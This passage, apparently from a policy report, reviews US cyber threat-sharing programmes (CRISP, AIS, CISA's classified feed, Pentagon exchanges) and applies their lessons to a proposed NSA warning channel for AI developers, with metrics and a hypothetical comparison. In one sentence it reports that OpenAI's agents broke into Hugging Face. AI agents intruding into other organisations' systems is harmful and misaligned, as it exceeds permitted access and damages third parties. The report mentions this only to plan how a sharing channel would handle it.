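The electricity industry's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also enforces security standards on utilities, so a utility that reports a break-in might fear a fine. To reassure its members, the ISAC keeps its staff and information separate from the corporation's enforcement work. The NSA would similarly have to keep threat reports separate from contract disputes.

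The energy sector also has a programme for detecting attacks that companies have not noticed, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). Participating utilities place a sensor at the edge of their networks, and analysts at a national laboratory compare the data it collects with government intelligence, some of it classified. If they find a match, they can warn the utility without revealing how the government knew what to look for.

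Only 68 of the more than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas companies that could have joined CRISP had done so by June 2022, according to GAO. But its members serve about three-quarters of US electricity customers, according to the Energy Department. Small utilities often cannot afford to take part, and some organisations in critical sectors have only 10 to 15 employees and few or no security specialists. Federal money helped build the programme, and representatives of the energy sector told GAO that it was important for companies with few resources. GAO did not report how quickly CRISP's warnings arrive or how many attacks they have stopped.

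### Automated sharing

The Department of Homeland Security started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. CISA runs the system, which passes unclassified indicators between computers without anyone having to write a report. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the latest figures.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
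| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

AIS was at its busiest in 2020. But in an audit of 2019 and 2020, DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made little progress in improving the quality of the information. SC Magazine reported that security professionals wanted better data and a more tangible benefit from joining. An ISAC told GAO that the feed was not tailored to particular sectors, so companies could not always tell how to act on it. Half the participants had left by the end of 2021.

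The volume of indicators shared through AIS collapsed in 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information into AIS. The volume recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined and supplied more than 80% of the indicators. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million.

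AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to just over $1 in 2024. It fell only because one large contributor had joined, but a manager could present the drop as a tenfold gain in efficiency.

The inspector general asked 135 AIS participants for their views, and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those ten said they found AIS useful, but companies that had given up on it would have had little reason to answer.

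### The classified feed that CISA gave up

CISA also ran a programme much closer to a classified channel. Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the government gave secret indicators to approved commercial providers, which used them to screen their customers' internet traffic. The customers never saw the indicators, so their staff did not need clearances.

About 15 organisations were using it in October 2022. CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators through it in 2023, shut it down that December, and shared no classified indicators in 2024. CISA told the inspector general that classified indicators had taken more technology and staff time "than any assumed successes warranted". The wording suggests that CISA had never measured the successes.

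This is the strongest evidence against building a secret feed of technical indicators for AI developers, but it is less informative about briefings. CISA continued to hold monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies, and the number of active private-sector clearances it maintained rose from 1,819 in 2023 to 1,991 in 2024. GAO received notes and agendas from these briefings but no evidence of their effect.

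CISA may have been right to drop the feed and keep the briefings. Technical indicators go out of date quickly, but a warning that a foreign service has recruited an engineer stays useful for longer.

### The Pentagon's two programmes

The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center runs an exchange for defence contractors that carries both classified and unclassified information. More than 1,000 companies take part, according to GAO. Mitch and colleagues note that, besides warnings, the centre offers members free forensic work and malware analysis, and that it removes details that would identify the company behind a report.

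A contractor with a suspicious file therefore has a practical reason to send it in. Defence contracts also generally require companies to report cyber incidents affecting sensitive defence information within 72 hours.

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which includes the AI Security Center, uses the agency's knowledge of foreign hackers to advise companies. GAO describes the center's work with industry and foreign partners but gives no figures for results. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA and the Cyber Crime Center were among four Pentagon bodies that had not fully carried out the 2015 law, MeriTalk reported. The newer joint review is more favourable, but it does not show how fast the NSA warned anyone or whether the warnings helped. The NSA is the agency best placed to run a channel for AI developers, but its public record of results is among the thinnest.

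### What went wrong repeatedly

**Delays build up before anyone sends a warning.** AIS delivers indicators almost instantly once an agency has decided to release them, but the review before release can take weeks or months. CyberScoop reported that an earlier joint review by the inspectors general also found policy and technical barriers to fast sharing.

Privacy rules can add to the delay. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration told GAO that classified reports sometimes describe an attack on an American company without naming the company. The officials then have to get the name released before they can warn it. An NSA report that called OpenAI "a US company" could cause the same delay.

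**Most companies send little back.** CISA told GAO that it received very few reports through its voluntary system for cyber incidents. Inspectors general had earlier found that some companies feared legal trouble or did not know what agencies would do with their reports. The nine organizations that told GAO the lack of voluntary sharing was a problem were all federal agencies. The industry groups GAO interviewed complained instead about what the government sent them.

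**Clearances don't always go to the people who need them.** CISA and the Treasury office both said they had enough clearances for their work. But Transportation Department officials said that companies without cleared staff missed some classified briefings. More clearances would help those companies if they went to people who run the networks as well as to executives.

The better programmes each dealt with one of these problems. The Treasury rewrites classified information before sending it, CRISP looks for attacks itself, and the Cyber Crime Center gives companies something useful in return for their reports. Personal contact also seems to matter, since 20 of the 21 bodies told GAO that strong relationships helped. But nobody has compared the programmes' results, so the evidence for their advantages is mostly that their designs are sensible.

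Government warnings also compete with other sources of threat intelligence. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of security staff who used threat intelligence, in which only 17% named ISACs as their main source and between 15% and 18% named a government programme. One of the study's interviewees said the government sends too many technical details that companies can get elsewhere and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend on security.

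### How far this carries over to AI developers

Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an NSA official can know the head of security at each one and call that person the same day. The agency can also tailor a warning to one company's systems instead of sending the same list to thousands of companies.

A channel with few members is fragile, though. AIS lost most of its volume when one agency left. If one of a channel's four developers left during a dispute with the Pentagon, it might be the one that saw the most attacks.

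Anonymity is also harder to protect. An ISAC can tell thousands of banks that "a member" lost data through a flaw in its payment system, and few could guess which bank it was. If the NSA told three developers that a fourth had lost code through its programming assistant, they would probably know which one, and might use the news to win its customers or hire its staff. The agency could reduce this risk by describing what the attacker did and leaving out what the victim got wrong.

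Competing banks share an interest in stopping fraud, because a fraud that works on one bank will often work on the next, and customers who lose faith in one may lose faith in all. AI developers have a similar shared interest in stopping spies and anyone trying to distill their models. But they have had less time to learn to trust each other, and each may believe that a rival's setback would help it win.

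AI developers also differ from power companies because they make the technology attackers use. A utility sees only attacks on itself, whereas a developer may see a hacker planning attacks on thirty other organisations. A channel for AI should therefore get more information from its members than the older programmes did, and judging it only by the warnings it sends developers would miss part of its value.

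A developer may be the source of an attack, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. For example, the NSA might warn Anthropic about a strange server that turns out to belong to a Google test gone wrong. An ISAC for banks rarely has to consider that the attacker may be another member's product. The channel would need a rule for these cases, such as calling the responsible developer before warning its rivals.

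CRISP would be hard to copy for AI developers. Its sensors reveal little about a utility's customers, but on a developer's network they could reveal who uses its models and when, even if the conversations are encrypted. A developer could instead run the government's indicators against its own logs. It could use its models to do this in minutes, and most of the delay would then be on the government's side.

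### Measures that are hard to fool

Neither the company nor the agency can judge the channel alone, because the company knows whether a warning was new to it and what it did in response, while the agency knows when it first had the information. Each should therefore keep a log, and a cleared inspector general should match a sample of entries across the two logs. Congress could require both logs when it authorises the channel.

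| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days from detection to usable warning | From the day the agency has the information to the day someone who can change the system may lawfully use it | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Share that was new | Warnings about something the company did not already know | A company may claim it knew in order to look competent |
| Share acted on | Warnings that led the company to search its systems or change something | Staff may run a token search |
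| Reports each way | Reports sent by each side, and how many got a useful answer | Either side can split one report into ten |
| Share released at a lower level | Classified warnings with a version that uncleared engineers can use | A vague version counts as much as a precise one |
| False alarms | Warnings acted on that turned out to be wrong | A very low rate may mean the agency is too cautious |
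| Cost | Spending by both sides, including staff time and secure rooms | Cost per warning falls when the agency sends more junk |

The first measure should be split into stages, because a delay in writing a report needs a different remedy from a delay in declassifying it.

A search that finds nothing should count as action, provided the developer reports the result. Mitch and colleagues describe an exchange in which the agencies send an unclassified warning about a phishing campaign and every developer reports back, including those that found no trace of it. The agencies combine the answers and give more details to the developers that found something. If three of four developers find nothing, the agencies learn that the attackers are probably interested in only one.

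Warnings about people need a separate score from warnings about servers. A false warning about a person could end an engineer's career, and a true one could justify several years of spending on the channel. Averaging the two kinds of warning together would hide these consequences.

### Two channels over one year

Suppose that in 2027 the NSA runs two channels, each with four developers of similar size. The first has a weekly classified briefing and 60 cleared people at the companies. The second has ten cleared people and no regular meetings, and officials call only when they have something specific to share. All the warnings in both channels concern computers rather than people and start out classified.

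| | Busy channel | Quiet channel |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings sent to companies | 1,200 | 40 |
| New to the company | 180 (15%) | 32 (80%) |
| Released in a form engineers could use | 96 (8%) | 34 (85%) |
| Median days from detection to usable warning, for those released | 38 | 4 |
| Acted on | 24 (2%) | 30 (75%) |
| False alarms among those acted on | 20 (83%) | 18 (60%) |
| Real threats among those acted on | 4 | 12 |
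| Attacks the warning helped to stop | 0 | 8 |
| Reports from companies | 600 | 50 |
| Company reports that got a useful answer | 12 (2%) | 45 (90%) |
| Total cost | $12 million | $3 million |

The busy channel would look impressive in an annual report, with 52 briefings, 1,200 warnings and 600 reports from industry. It might also pass an audit like those under the 2015 law if officials had classified everything correctly, removed personal details and sent each warning as soon as their procedures allowed.

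But it stopped no attacks, because three of its four warnings about real threats concerned break-ins the companies were already dealing with, and the fourth arrived after the intruder had left. The quiet channel sent a thirtieth as many warnings and helped stop eight attacks, at a cost of $375,000 per attack stopped. More than half the warnings its companies acted on were false alarms, which is tolerable if each one takes an engineer an afternoon to check.

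The delays in handling one warning show where the busy channel went wrong. On 1 March the NSA learns that a foreign unit is using a certain server to attack AI companies. Its analysts finish their report on 10 March but do not present it until the next suitable briefing on 20 March, five days after the unit abandoned the server. The cleared staff then wait until 8 April for a version that their engineers may use.

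Half of the 38 days were spent waiting for release at a lower classification level, and ten were spent waiting for a meeting. Faster clearances would not have saved any time, because the people at the briefing already had clearances. In the quiet channel, an official writes the unclassified version at the same time as the report and sends it on 5 March, ten days before the unit moves on.

The busy channel may still have been useful to the government, because the 600 company reports could have helped the NSA track foreign hackers even though the agency answered only 12. In that case the NSA should describe the channel as intelligence collection and justify its cost on those grounds.

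One year's results would not show whether either channel works. Eight successes is a small number, and the quiet channel might stop only three attacks the next year because of bad luck or because attackers had moved on. It is also hard to prove that an attack would have succeeded without the warning. If the busy channel had prevented the theft of one frontier model, it would have been worth the $12 million, even if its other figures were poor.

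Because real successes are rare, the two sides should also run drills. An agency could set up a harmless server, plant a few connections to it in a developer's logs with one executive's approval, and then write a classified report attributing the server to a foreign service. Everyone else would handle the report normally. The agency could time each stage and see whether the developer's engineers found the planted connections. A drill in January would have revealed the busy channel's 19-day wait for release before a real attacker exploited it.
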